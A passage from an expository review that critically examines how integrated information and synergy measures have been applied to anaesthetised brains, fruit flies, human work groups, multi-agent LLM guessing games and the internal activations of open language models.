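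The ranking also depended on the overall strength of the connections. The researchers had set it to 90 per cent of the level at which the signals would become unstable. At 50 per cent, the two optimised networks scored higher than the ring on the whole-minus-sum measure. A difference in score between two brains, or between two states of one brain, could therefore reflect the overall strength of the connections rather than their arrangement.

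### Anaesthesia and brain injury

In people and animals, researchers know neither the true value of integrated information nor the brain's full wiring. They can only check whether the proxy falls when consciousness is lost and rises when it returns. Even this check is uncertain, because most of these studies, like those of PCI, infer unconsciousness from a failure to respond.

Kim, Hudetz and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, analysed EEG from 19 volunteers. Ten received ketamine, and nine received propofol followed by isoflurane. Searching every cut of 96 channels was infeasible, so they drew 600 random sets of eight channels, found the weakest two-way cut in each set and averaged the results. They did this separately for five frequency bands.

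The results did not fit the simple prediction. During both ketamine and propofol anaesthesia, the measure fell in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. Under deep isoflurane anaesthesia, the brain alternates between bursts of activity and near silence. The measure was close to 0 during the silences, but as high as in waking or higher during the bursts. In the alpha band, it also did not return to its starting level once the volunteers were responding again. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the high values under anaesthesia do not match what they expected from IIT.

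The measure may be part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues call it Φ_AR, but the formula they print adds up the uncertainty about each part, which makes it a linear version of stochastic interaction. (A review by Mediano and colleagues lists the measure as Φ*.) Stochastic interaction rises without limit when channels share noise. Neighbouring scalp electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so a large wave that reaches many of them could raise the score without any change in how brain regions affect one another.

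The same review cites another study, in which the whole-minus-sum measure fell in the gamma band under anaesthesia. Kim and colleagues found a rise in that band, but the two findings need not conflict, because more shared noise lowered one measure and raised the other in the two-unit simulation above.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) has also given mixed results. It tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity with a delay of seconds. *An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* applied the IIT 3.0 calculation to scans of 17 volunteers sedated with propofol. Φ behaved differently across brain networks. It closely followed the volunteers' level of consciousness in two of them, the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks, which support higher-order thinking. One or two of several networks may match by chance, so this finding needs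 a test in new volunteers with those two networks named in advance.

*A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* applied the corrected measure Φ_R to fMRI data from people under propofol and patients with severe brain injuries. In some regions, Φ_R fell when consciousness was lost, whether the cause was propofol or brain injury, and rose again on recovery. The original whole-minus-sum measure showed no consistent fall. The paper concludes that the data support both the correction and the theory behind it.

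That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, Φ_R is the whole-minus-sum measure with doubly redundant information added back, so if Φ_R falls and the whole-minus-sum measure does not, the doubly redundant information must have fallen at least as much as Φ_R did. The brain regions may then have been losing redundant information as well as integrated information. Second, it is circular to prefer Φ_R because it falls under anaesthesia and then count the same fall as evidence that consciousness depends on integration.

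*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* provides new data, which can remove the circularity. It reports Φ_R for every pair of brain regions in 15 people, 5 macaques, 4 marmosets and 43 mice. The average fell under every anaesthetic except a combination of medetomidine and isoflurane in mice. This fall is unlikely to be due to chance because it recurs across four species and several drugs. The lower average shows that links between pairs of regions weakened, but it does not show that the brain stopped working as a whole. Anaesthetics can also act directly on blood vessels, and fMRI cannot easily separate those effects from effects on neurons.

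### The fruit fly experiment

*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* (Leung, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to apply IIT's formula to recordings from inside a brain. The recordings came from 13 fruit flies, awake and under isoflurane, with 15 recording sites per fly along a probe running from the edge of the brain to its centre. The researchers treated every set of four sites as a system, which gave 1,365 systems per fly. They counted a site as "on" when its voltage was above its median, and filled in the transition table by counting how the states changed over 4 milliseconds. They then calculated Φ as IIT 3.0 defines it and averaged it over states, weighting each state by how often it occurred.

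Φ fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. The average drop was 0.012. Judging by the reported *t* statistic, that is roughly 0.7 of the standard deviation between flies, which is a fairly large effect. The evidence for a fall is only moderately strong, with a *p*-value of 0.013 in a one-sided test.

Leung and colleagues also infer that signals travel in both directions throughout the fly's brain, since a purely feed-forward system would have a Φ of 0. This inference is less secure than their finding that Φ falls under anaesthesia, because a short recording or a hidden driver can make Φ positive even without feedback.

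### What else anaesthesia changes

If a measure falls under anaesthesia, it responds to something that anaesthesia changes. That may be integration, but anaesthesia also slows brain rhythms and makes signals less varied.

The fly study contains evidence that less varied signals could explain much of the result. IIT 3.0 gives a φ value to each group of sites within a system, including single sites. The single-site values generally contributed nothing to Φ, yet their accuracy in distinguishing waking from anaesthesia differed from Φ's by less than 1 percentage point. Munoz, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, found that isoflurane reduces the complexity of fly recordings even in single channels. One channel can't show whether the parts of a brain are integrated, so at least some of what Φ detects may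 be a change within each signal.

When Leung and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on the same fly, using all 15 φ values from a set of four sites instead of Φ alone raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when they tested it on a fly that was not in the training data. The extra values are therefore useful mainly when there is a waking baseline from the same individual, which doctors often lack for a patient with a brain injury.

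Slower activity can also change a score while the connections between units stay the same. Suppose each of two units passes 0.2 of its value to the other at every step and receives independent noise. If each also begins to keep 0.7 of its own value, the signals vary more slowly. Causal density then rises from 0.03 to 0.06 bits and stochastic interaction from 0.06 to 0.12, while the whole-minus-sum measure drops from 0.06 to −0.20. An analyst who saw only the whole-minus-sum scores might conclude that the connections between the units had weakened.

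A broader change in the state of the network could cause several of these effects. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, hypothesise that integrated information is high when a network is near criticality, which they describe as a balance between varied activity and the constraints of fixed wiring. They also hypothesise that a brain moves away from this balance when it loses consciousness. Signal diversity might well fall at the same time as integration, so the two drops would not be independent evidence.

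Separating these explanations requires cases where they predict different results. According to Mediano and colleagues, psychedelic drugs make brain signals more varied while connections between regions break down, so a measure that rises under psychedelics probably tracks diversity, and one that falls probably tracks connectivity. Seizures are another useful case because they can make brain activity more synchronised while the patient loses awareness. *Consciousness transitions during epilepsy seizures through the lens of integrated information theory* (Baglivo, Campora and colleagues, 2024) compared Φ_AR with a clinical scale of consciousness in six patients. It used electrodes inside the brain but outside the region where the seizures began, which reduces the risk of measuring only the seizure itself. Natural sleep would also help, because consciousness fades and returns without any drug.

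### Checks to ask of a new estimate

Most of the problems above would show up in tests that a researcher can run before looking at the real data. A reader should expect a new estimate to come with at least these:

- Recovery of known values. The researcher runs the entire analysis on simulated networks with a known φ or Φ, using recordings as short, noisy and incomplete as the real ones. The report should give the errors for individual networks, because a high correlation across a mixed group can hide them. Some of the networks should have a true value of 0.
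- A disconnected control. One can combine half the channels from one person with half from another person in the same condition. Nothing passes between the two halves, so the loss at that cut should be close to 0. If the method searches for the weakest cut, it should find this one or another that loses no more.
- A shared-noise control. This calls for simulated units that have no connections but have the same rhythms as the real channels and noise that is just as correlated. Any score well above 0 shows how much a common driver could contribute.
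- Stability across grain. The analysis should be repeated with other time steps, other thresholds for "on" and other selections of channels. Leung and colleagues, for example, also tried steps of 2 and 6 milliseconds. The value itself may change, but a conclusion that reverses at a neighbouring setting is not worth much.
- Agreement between measures. The second measure should have different weaknesses from the first, as causal density does from Φ_R. It also helps to report the complexity of single channels, in case that accounts for the whole effect. The opposite results in the gamma band would be much easier to interpret if both studies had reported both measures.

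## Groups and AI agents measured from what they do

When the system is a group, each member counts as a unit, and the member's visible behaviour, such as speaking or staying silent, is the unit's state. In a group of four people, four microphones can record every unit, which brain researchers can almost never do. Any integrated information value computed from this record describes the group. The value would be the same if a device that spoke at the same moments replaced one member, so it shows nothing about what goes on inside a member.

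### Work groups, Wikipedia editors and the Internet

*Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) applied two of Barrett and Seth's measures to groups of people and computers to see whether groups that score higher also perform better.

The first data set came from 68 groups of four people, who did tasks such as brainstorming uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles and copying text into a shared editor. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single score, which Engel and Malone call collective intelligence, captured about 40 per cent of the variation in performance. Some groups sat together and talked, while others could only type messages. The other two data sets were the edit histories of 999 Wikipedia articles and samples of traffic on an Internet backbone link between 2008 and 2014.

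| Data | Unit | A unit is "on" when it | Time step | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that talked | Person | Is speaking | 200 ms, with a lag of 2 seconds | Φ_E, weakest two-way cut |
| Groups that typed | Person | Wrote the current line | One line of chat | Φ_E, weakest two-way cut |
| Wikipedia articles | Editor | Made the current edit | One edit | Φ_AR, every unit a separate part |
| Internet traffic | Computer | Sent a packet | 100 ms | Φ_AR, every unit a separate part |

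*Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017), the preprint of the same study, reports a correlation between Φ_E and collective intelligence of 0.40 for the groups that talked and 0.35 for those that typed. The published version combines the two conditions and gives 0.37 for 61 groups. With that many groups, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.13 to 0.57. Removing one borderline outlier lowers the measured correlation to 0.29, which would account for about 8 per cent of the variation in collective intelligence.

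On Wikipedia, Φ_AR was higher for groups whose articles went on to reach a higher quality grade, but the rank correlations were weak, between 0.07 and 0.13 depending on the period analysed. Φ_AR also rose with the number of editors and fell with the number of edits per editor. After allowing for both, Φ_AR still varied with quality overall, but it did not rise steadily from grade to grade. Groups that edited A-class articles scored 1.29 higher than those that edited C-class articles, the lowest grade in the study. Groups that edited featured articles, the highest grade, scored only 0.37 higher than the C-class groups, a difference that chance could easily explain.

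Engel and Malone had no measure of performance for the Internet. In samples of 100 computers, they found that Φ_AR increased over the six years. The increase appeared with three sampling methods that followed the traffic between computers, but not when they chose computers completely at random. It also depends on a correction for a drop in scores when the recording site changed its hardware.

### How the coding limits the scores

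Two of these data sets have a problem that comes from the coding. In a chat, exactly one person is "on" at each step, so the states of any three people reveal the state of the fourth. If the other three are off, the fourth must have written the line. Those three therefore carry exactly as much information about the next step as all four do. Cutting off the fourth person gives

Φ_E = total − total − (what the fourth person's state tells about their own next state)

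which can never be above 0. The weakest cut can't score above 0 either, whether or not the analyst normalises. For example, suppose four people write one line each in strict rotation. The present state gives 2 bits about the next one, but Φ_E across the weakest cut is −0.12 bits. Four people who write in random order score 0, so the group with no coordination at all gets the higher score.

If Engel and Malone applied the formula as printed, the correlation for the groups that typed means that the better groups had negative scores closer to 0. Often this would mean only that nobody's turns were easy to predict from their own previous turn. The pooled results don't show whether the scores were negative, because Engel and Malone standardised them within each condition before pooling. They also print the formula for stochastic interaction and present Φ_E as another way to calculate the same thing,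 but the two can differ greatly, as they did for the uncoupled pair of noisy signals.

The Wikipedia coding causes a similar problem for Φ_AR. Since exactly one editor is "on" at each step, any editor's state follows from the others'. The spread of the whole system and the spread of the prediction errors, as measured by the determinant, are therefore both exactly 0. The formula divides one by the other, so it is undefined unless the analyst leaves out at least one editor. Software may still return a number because of rounding errors. Engel and Malone report missing or extreme values in 19.5 per cent of cases, which they attribute mostly to editors whose state hardly varied. They dropped the least variable 5 per cent of editors and repeated this until the result looked valid. In the other cases, it is hard to tell how much of the score is rounding error.

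They also counted every negative result as extreme, although they acknowledge that Φ_AR can be negative. In the Internet data, where several computers can be "on" at once, 67 per cent of cases had missing or extreme values before they dropped any computers.

The groups that talked are the strongest evidence, because several people can speak at once and the coding doesn't determine the result. But the *p*-value for that correlation is 0.047, and the measure may be an indirect measure of something simpler. If one person does all the talking, the record contains little information, so a group in which everyone takes part can score higher. Engel and Malone list members' relative participation as an alternative for future work to test, and say that the quantities used to calculate Φ_E might predict performance as well as Φ_E does. The tasks could also act as a common driver, since a brainstorming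 task gets everyone talking and a puzzle may keep everyone quiet. Engel and Malone assumed that the statistics of each record stayed constant over time but did not test this.

### What the scores imply about group minds

In the published paper, Engel and Malone say that a kind of complexity that neuroscientists consider necessary but not sufficient for consciousness also seems to be present in groups that perform well. They do not claim that groups are conscious. The preprint goes further in a passage labeled as speculation, drawing an analogy between people, who generally perform better when they are more conscious, and groups, which performed better when their scores were higher. The analogy is weak because many things improve performance without making anything more conscious.

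The preprint also describes a dispute between two philosophers. Christian List thinks that groups can be aware in a functional sense but have no experience, partly because he expects their integrated information to be much lower than that of individuals. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who thinks consciousness is physical has no principled reason to rule out conscious groups. Engel and Malone's scores can't test List's expectation, because Engel and Malone treated four people as four on-off units, and nobody has a comparable number for any one of those people's brains.

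IIT would require that comparison, since the theory allows only the system with the highest φ among overlapping candidates to be conscious. Engel and Malone object to this rule. They imagine a democracy whose citizens become ever more closely connected online. If its φ one day exceeded that of each citizen, all the citizens would suddenly become unconscious, even if nothing in their own brains had changed. They suggest weakening or dropping the rule so that a group and its members could both be conscious. A correlation between turn-taking and puzzle scores doesn't support either version of the theory.

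### Ten agents and a hidden number

Groups of AI agents are easier to study because the experimenter can change the members' instructions and run the same game hundreds of times. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1, each choose a whole number from 0 to 50. The numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know how many others are playing or what the others chose.

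Agents that all behave the same way usually can't win. If the target is 137, ten guesses of 13 add up to 130 and ten guesses of 14 add up to 140, so the group swings between too low and too high. To hit the target, the agents have to differ, for example with seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13.

Riedl ran 200 games under each of three sets of instructions. The plain instructions explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a short description of a character with a name, job and personality. In the third condition, agents with personas were also told to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the ability to reason about what others think. The success rate did not differ significantly between conditions.

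### Testing the agents for synergy

Riedl converted each guess into its distance from an equal share of the target and sorted these distances into a higher and a lower bin. One test measures, for every pair of agents, how much information their present states together provide about their joint next state beyond what either state provides alone. This is synergy over time, and the group's score is the median over all pairs. Another test uses the group's error, which is the total minus the target. It measures the information that the present error provides about the next error, then subtracts the information that each agent's present state provides about that next error. This test is related to the whole-minus-sum measure, but it uses the future of the group's error in place of the parts' own futures.

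Short games can produce synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the scores with those of shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round, which destroys any stable roles. Another reorders short blocks of rounds. According to the paper's appendix, this second shuffle moves all ten agents' guesses together, so it mainly destroys the order of events. Agents that ignored one another and responded only to "too high" or "too low" could still score higher than this shuffled data. Riedl therefore added another control that removes the behaviour expected from simple simulated agents that keep halving the range.

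On the pair test, 32 per cent of the groups had a *p*-value below 0.05. Only 3.5 per cent did on the group-error test, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. A joint test across all the games was still highly significant, which can happen when *p*-values are low in general or a few are extremely small. After correction for the shuffled scores, the median on the group-error test was above 0 in all three conditions.

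Which condition has the most synergy depends on the control. The table gives results for the pair test. The last two rows use three bins instead of two and give the *p*-value from testing whether synergy is above its shuffled level.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy (two bins) | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| *p*-value after removing a linear trend over time | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
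| *p*-value after removing the behaviour of the simulated agents | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl interprets the last row as isolating real coordination and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. This is reasonable because the simulated agents account for the shared feedback better than a straight line does. But the result reverses between two defensible controls, so it needs to be repeated with the control chosen in advance.

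The theory-of-mind groups differed more clearly from the others on another measure. The present states of three of their agents together helped predict the group's next error, which was not the case in the other conditions. But the three agents predicted it no better than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that agents aligning in pairs held these groups together. In ΦID terms, much of the information their members' states gave about the group's future was redundant.

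### Synergy, redundancy and winning

Comparing synergy with success is difficult because a game ends when the group wins. Failing groups play longer and have more time to develop coordination, which could make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. About 23 per cent of the games had ended by then, and Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate.

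Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 and a *p*-value of 0.014. Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the effect of synergy on the odds of winning by about 1.27, and vice versa. Riedl proposes that redundancy keeps the agents working towards the same total while synergy lets them contribute different amounts. This fits the game well, since a group that needs seven guesses of 14 and three of 13 must aim for the same total with different guesses. The evidence is still thin because it comes from one game, and a separate analysis of whether the theory-of-mind instructions improved success by increasing synergy was inconclusive (*p* = 0.053).

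Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5 and 14 per cent of their games, depending on the instructions, and groups running on three larger models won between 51 and 75 per cent. The joint pair test was significant for all four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, so this kind of synergy does not guarantee that a group can do the task.

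### How far the agent results reach

Riedl and Rosas (2026) review these experiments in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* and consider them confirmation that the groups are more than the sum of their members. Riedl is an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment. Their paper also sets out rules for reporting synergy, some of which limit what the agent experiments can show. Researchers have to choose the parts, target, time lag and definition of redundancy because the theory doesn't specify them, so any claim holds only for those choices. Complex group behaviour can also come from a simpler mechanism, so researchers have to intervene or compare models to establish what the mechanism is.

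Riedl and Rosas also warn that the group-error test can be positive without synergy between agents. If each agent's guess alone gives almost no information about the next error, there is little to subtract, and the score reflects the group's error. For example, suppose ten agents' guesses vary independently in one round. A referee announces the exact error, and all ten adjust to it, so that the present error gives 1 bit of information about the next one. If the signals are Gaussian, each agent's guess gives only 0.056 bits. The score is 1 − 10 × 0.056 = 0.44 bits, although no agent has considered what any other might do. Riedl controlled for this with simulated agents, and the median score stayed above 0.

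None of these scores is φ, and φ for the ten agents may well be 0. If the referee's messages count as outside the system, IIT holds them fixed. No agent's guess can then affect another agent's next guess, so cutting the agents apart makes no difference to what they do next. Counting the referee as an eleventh unit creates a loop, since every guess feeds into the total and the result goes back to every agent. The table would still be hard to define, because each agent receives the whole history of the game, not just the last round. Riedl says synergy in these groups should not be taken to imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that it also arises in very simple systems.

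### A closed model seen through its text

An outsider studying a single commercial chatbot usually sees only its text, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). The chatbot has no members to treat as units, and its stream of tokens is a single signal with no parts to cut. An analyst could split the stream artificially, for example into odd- and even-numbered tokens, but this would divide the text rather than the system that wrote it.

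The analyst can still calculate several things:

- Lempel-Ziv complexity and other measures of diversity need only the text.
- If the provider returns token probabilities, they show how uncertain the model was at each step. They also show how much the context mattered. If a word has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the preceding paragraph and 1 in 2 with it, the paragraph made that word 500 times as likely, which is about 9 bits of information.
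- By changing the prompt, the analyst can intervene on the input and test for synergy between parts of it. Suppose a prompt contains two random binary digits and asks whether they match. A model that answers correctly needs both, since either digit alone gives 0 bits about the answer and the two together give 1 bit.

The last test comes closest to integration, because the answer depends on a combination. But a single logic gate with no feedback also passes it, and its φ is 0, which illustrates the earlier proof that behaviour does not determine φ. The proof also applies to token probabilities, because they are just a more detailed output. Two machines could return identical probabilities even if one stored its intermediate results between tokens and the other recalculated them every time.

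A one-step transition table for the text wouldn't help either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would have 2.5 billion entries, but a reply of 1,000 tokens provides only 999 transitions from which to estimate them. The next token also depends on all the text the model has been given, not only on the last token, so each row would average over different contexts.

### "Intrinsic information" as a training reward

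Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, calculated a quantity from IIT, which they call "intrinsic information", for every token that a model produced, and used it as a reward in training. Calculating it requires access to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, so a chatbot's text output alone is not enough.

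Akbari and colleagues first adjust the embeddings of the reply according to the prompt, then compress them to a few dimensions, four or five in the main experiments. Each dimension becomes a unit, which is "on" if its value is above the overall average. Four units have 16 possible states, so every token in the reply becomes one of 16 patterns. Counting how often one pattern follows another gives a transition table. For each token, the reward on the effect side is

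*p* × log₂(*p* / *p̄*)

where *p* is the probability of the next state that the current one most favours, by this same measure, and *p̄* is the average probability of that next state over all starting states. A similar term runs backwards to the likely previous state. The sum of the two is the token's intrinsic information, and the reward adds this up over the reply.

This resembles the loss in the recipe for φ, but without a cut. It compares the present state with an average starting state, so it measures how strongly one state leads to the next, not whether the units depend on each other. Two units that each copy themselves perfectly have a *p* of 1 and a *p̄* of 1/4, which gives 2 ibits in each direction and 4 in total. Two units that copy each other get the same score, so the reward can't distinguish these two networks, which φ was designed to tell apart.

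The units are also summaries of the embeddings rather than parts of the machine in IIT's sense, and Akbari and colleagues assume that they are all connected to one another. The score is highest when each pattern leads to exactly one next pattern, as it would in a text that cycled through all 16 patterns in a fixed order. But under the 2026 cap, a fully deterministic system of this kind would have a φ of 0.

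Akbari and colleagues also tried a reward based on Φ, but it worked less well, and they could calculate it for at most three units. Rewarding intrinsic information together with correct answers made a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters more concise. On a set of difficult science questions, its replies were up to 31 per cent shorter than before training, and its accuracy rose from 17 to 23 per cent. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy to 40 per cent, so the combined reward gave shorter replies but a smaller gain in accuracy. Akbari and colleagues say that the features they reward don't imply that the model is conscious. A simpler explanation for the shorter replies is that the reward favours predictable sequences, which fits their finding that the model's output became less varied.

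### Text learned from people

A further problem with any measure computed from a chatbot's text is that the model learned to write from human text. Training rewards it for giving high probabilities to the words people wrote. The better it does this, the more closely its own text will match human text on any statistic, including measures of complexity and integration. Training would therefore produce a human-like score whether or not the model has any experience.

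The same applies to the content of the text. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious or will "merely mimic the outward signs of consciousness", and that people will have to decide how to treat them before anyone finds out. Such signs can appear easily. In the guessing game, one of Riedl's agents explained its choice of number with the words "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)", taking the cattle from the persona in its prompt.

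## Language models measured from activations and ablations

Anyone can download an open language model, run it and record every intermediate number it computes. A chatbot's text alone reveals little about these steps. The model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The layer adds the results to the list. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. Each pass runs only from the first layer to the last. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A researcher can record what any head produces at any token (its activation), overwrite that activation, remove the head (an ablation) or retrain some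 heads and leave the rest unchanged.

### Token order as time

Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, calculated Φ from recordings of this kind, using the formulas of both IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0. Li ran theory-of-mind test questions and human answers to them through four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B), which generated no text. The tests ask what a character in a story believes, hints at or means by an ironic remark. The answers had already been scored, so Li could check whether better answers had a higher Φ.

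These models represent each token as 4,096 numbers (8,192 in the larger Llama). To put each answer token in context, Li first replaced its numbers with a weighted average of the question tokens' numbers, giving the most weight to the question tokens most similar to it. Li then used principal component analysis to reduce the thousands of numbers to the four weighted sums that varied most. Each sum became a unit that was "on" when the sum was above its own average, and each token was one time step. Li counted how often each of the 16 possible states led to each next state, calculated Φ for each state from the resulting table, and averaged the results, weighting each state by how often it occurred.

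A typical answer was too short to fill a table. Li therefore joined answers that had the same score, added variations written by commercial chatbots, and searched for sequences of about 50 to 1,000 tokens in which a statistical test found no memory beyond one step. Fifty tokens give only 49 transitions, or about three for each row of the table, and a test with so little data will rarely detect such memory.

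Li set three criteria. Better answers had to have a higher average Φ for more than 80 per cent of the questions in a test, the difference had to be statistically significant, and Φ had to predict the scores better than a simple summary of the same four numbers, taken from the first and last tokens. In the main analysis, no combination of model, layer and test met all three criteria, and the simple summary nearly always predicted the scores better than Φ did. Li concludes that the representations show no statistically significant sign of consciousness.

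When Li compared layers, four cases met the first two criteria, three of them on the hinting test in deeper layers of the smaller Llama. Chance could explain these cases, because the hinting, false-belief and irony tests had only 13, 19 and 12 usable questions, and Li tried roughly 100 combinations of model, layer and version of IIT on each test. Even if Φ were unrelated to the scores, about three combinations would pass the 80 per cent mark. The significance test does little to rule out chance, because it counts ten reshuffled versions of the same material as separate samples.

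Li also ran the analysis with the order of the dimensions shuffled. This time two cases met all three criteria, both in the last layer of Mixtral on a test called Strange Stories, and Li calls them a tentative indication of consciousness. But principal component analysis doesn't depend on the order of the dimensions. If Li shuffled every token the same way, the four units would be the same as before, except that some might have their 0s and 1s swapped. If each answer had its own shuffle, the joined record would mix up unrelated dimensions. Either way, the result is not evidence of how parts of the model interact.

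The larger problem is the assumption that one token's representation causes the next. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, for the current and earlier tokens, and never from its own output for an earlier token. When a model reads a fixed text, an experimenter could change a layer's output for the tenth token in any way without affecting that layer's output for the eleventh. A transition table made by intervention would therefore have the same probabilities in every row, and φ would be 0. Successive representations are related only because the same text and the same lower layers produce both. Li's counts come from a passive recording, so they make this common cause look like influence. Li gives 0.37 for IIT 3.0 and 8.3 for IIT 4.0 as examples of the resulting values.

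IIT also probably doesn't predict the pattern Li was looking for, because everyone who answered was a conscious adult, and missing a hint doesn't make a person less conscious. Li acknowledges that even meeting all three criteria would not show that the representations are conscious.

### Removing one head from GPT-2

In *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025) disabled one attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and tested how well the model then predicted five sentences of six to nine words. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts the change in perplexity into bits.

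| Subject of the sentence | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change | Change in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke patient | 88.18 | 84.81 | −3.37 | −0.06 |
| AI in medicine | 90.02 | 84.32 | −5.70 | −0.09 |
| Opening a door | 28.41 | 27.57 | −0.83 | −0.04 |
| Neural networks and the brain | 31.15 | 32.02 | +0.87 | +0.04 |
| Perplexity itself | 136.93 | 148.22 | +11.29 | +0.11 |

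Shin and colleagues treat the ablation as a substitute for IIT's cut. They reason that a model that still works without one of its parts doesn't depend on its parts acting together, and conclude that Φ is close to zero.

An ablation removes a unit, whereas a cut keeps every unit and replaces the signals between two groups with noise. The loss from a cut is the change in what the units do next, but in these ablations the researchers looked only at the model's final predictions. The two procedures can give opposite results. Removing one of two self-copying units destroys half of the output, although their φ is 0. In a large network where every unit follows the majority of the others, removing one unit hardly changes anything, although the units all depend on one another. Similarly, the death of a single neuron rarely changes what a person says, but this is not taken as evidence that the brain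 has no integration.

Ablating this head lowered perplexity, which shows that the head was influencing the predictions, just as a rise would have. Even a head with no effect would be little evidence. Cutting it off from the other heads would make no difference, so φ would be 0 for any system that included it, but under IIT the other 143 heads would still have to be considered without it.

Shin and colleagues also interpret the results in a way that makes it hard for the experiment to count against their conclusion. They take the small changes as evidence of a low Φ, but say that the large one is local and not evidence of a Φ above zero. They do caution that an attention head is not a self-contained mechanism in IIT's sense.

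Their conclusion comes from the architecture. They argue that a language model's parts work largely in parallel, that its behaviour depends on outside input, and that it keeps no internal state from one token to the next. If a single pass has no loops, φ for the network is 0, as explained earlier for all loop-free networks, and no ablation is needed to show this. The requirement of a lasting internal state is less clearly part of the theory, since it isn't one of IIT's axioms and φ is calculated over a single time step. φ depends instead on whether the units form a loop, which depends on how one treats the tokens that go back into the model.

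### Synergy between pairs of heads

Other researchers have set Φ aside and used ΦID to look for redundant and synergistic information. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) uses attention heads as the units and each newly written token as a time step. It covers models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, the units are instead "experts", alternative small networks within a layer, only some of which process any given token.

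Each model generated 100 tokens for each of 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector as a measure of how strongly the head was responding. For every pair of heads, they calculated two of ΦID's sixteen pieces: the information that was synergistic at both the current token and the next, and the information that was redundant at both. They averaged each quantity over all the pairs that included a given head, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted one rank from the other.

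Heads in the middle layers ranked as mainly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mainly redundant. In Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies of the model throughout training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone can't explain it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the pattern with earlier findings in the human brain, where redundancy dominates in sensory and motor areas and synergy in the areas between them.

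Ablations also tested whether the synergy ranking picks out heads that matter. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. In this test, the damaged model predicted text the intact model had written, so early mistakes could not accumulate. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced accuracy least.

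Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also retrained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half, by about 1.4 times the standard deviation between runs, or the redundant half, by about 5.0 times. With only five runs for each method, the true advantage over a random half could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 2.8 standard deviations. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference. They suggest that supervised training encourages memorising, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages solutions that generalise.

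Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), a separate group, found a similar pattern with the same scores in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They recorded five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families as the models answered ten school mathematics questions. In all five, the heads that scored as synergistic were concentrated in the middle layers. Removing these heads first from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reduced its accuracy the most, and removing the redundant heads first reduced it the least.

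Zhang and colleagues also tested what the middle layers do without relying on ΦID. They gave the models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used the middle layers. At the same depth, it was harder to recover which word the model had just read. The middle layers therefore seem to handle relations more than particular words. But the synergy pattern changed with the choice of units. When they used the small networks in each layer instead of the heads, synergy increased more gradually and peaked later in the model.

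### What the synergy score picks up

These scores are relative, because subtracting ranks always puts some heads at the top, even in a network with hardly any synergy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing layers across models. The scores therefore show where synergy is highest relative to redundancy, but not how much synergy a model has.

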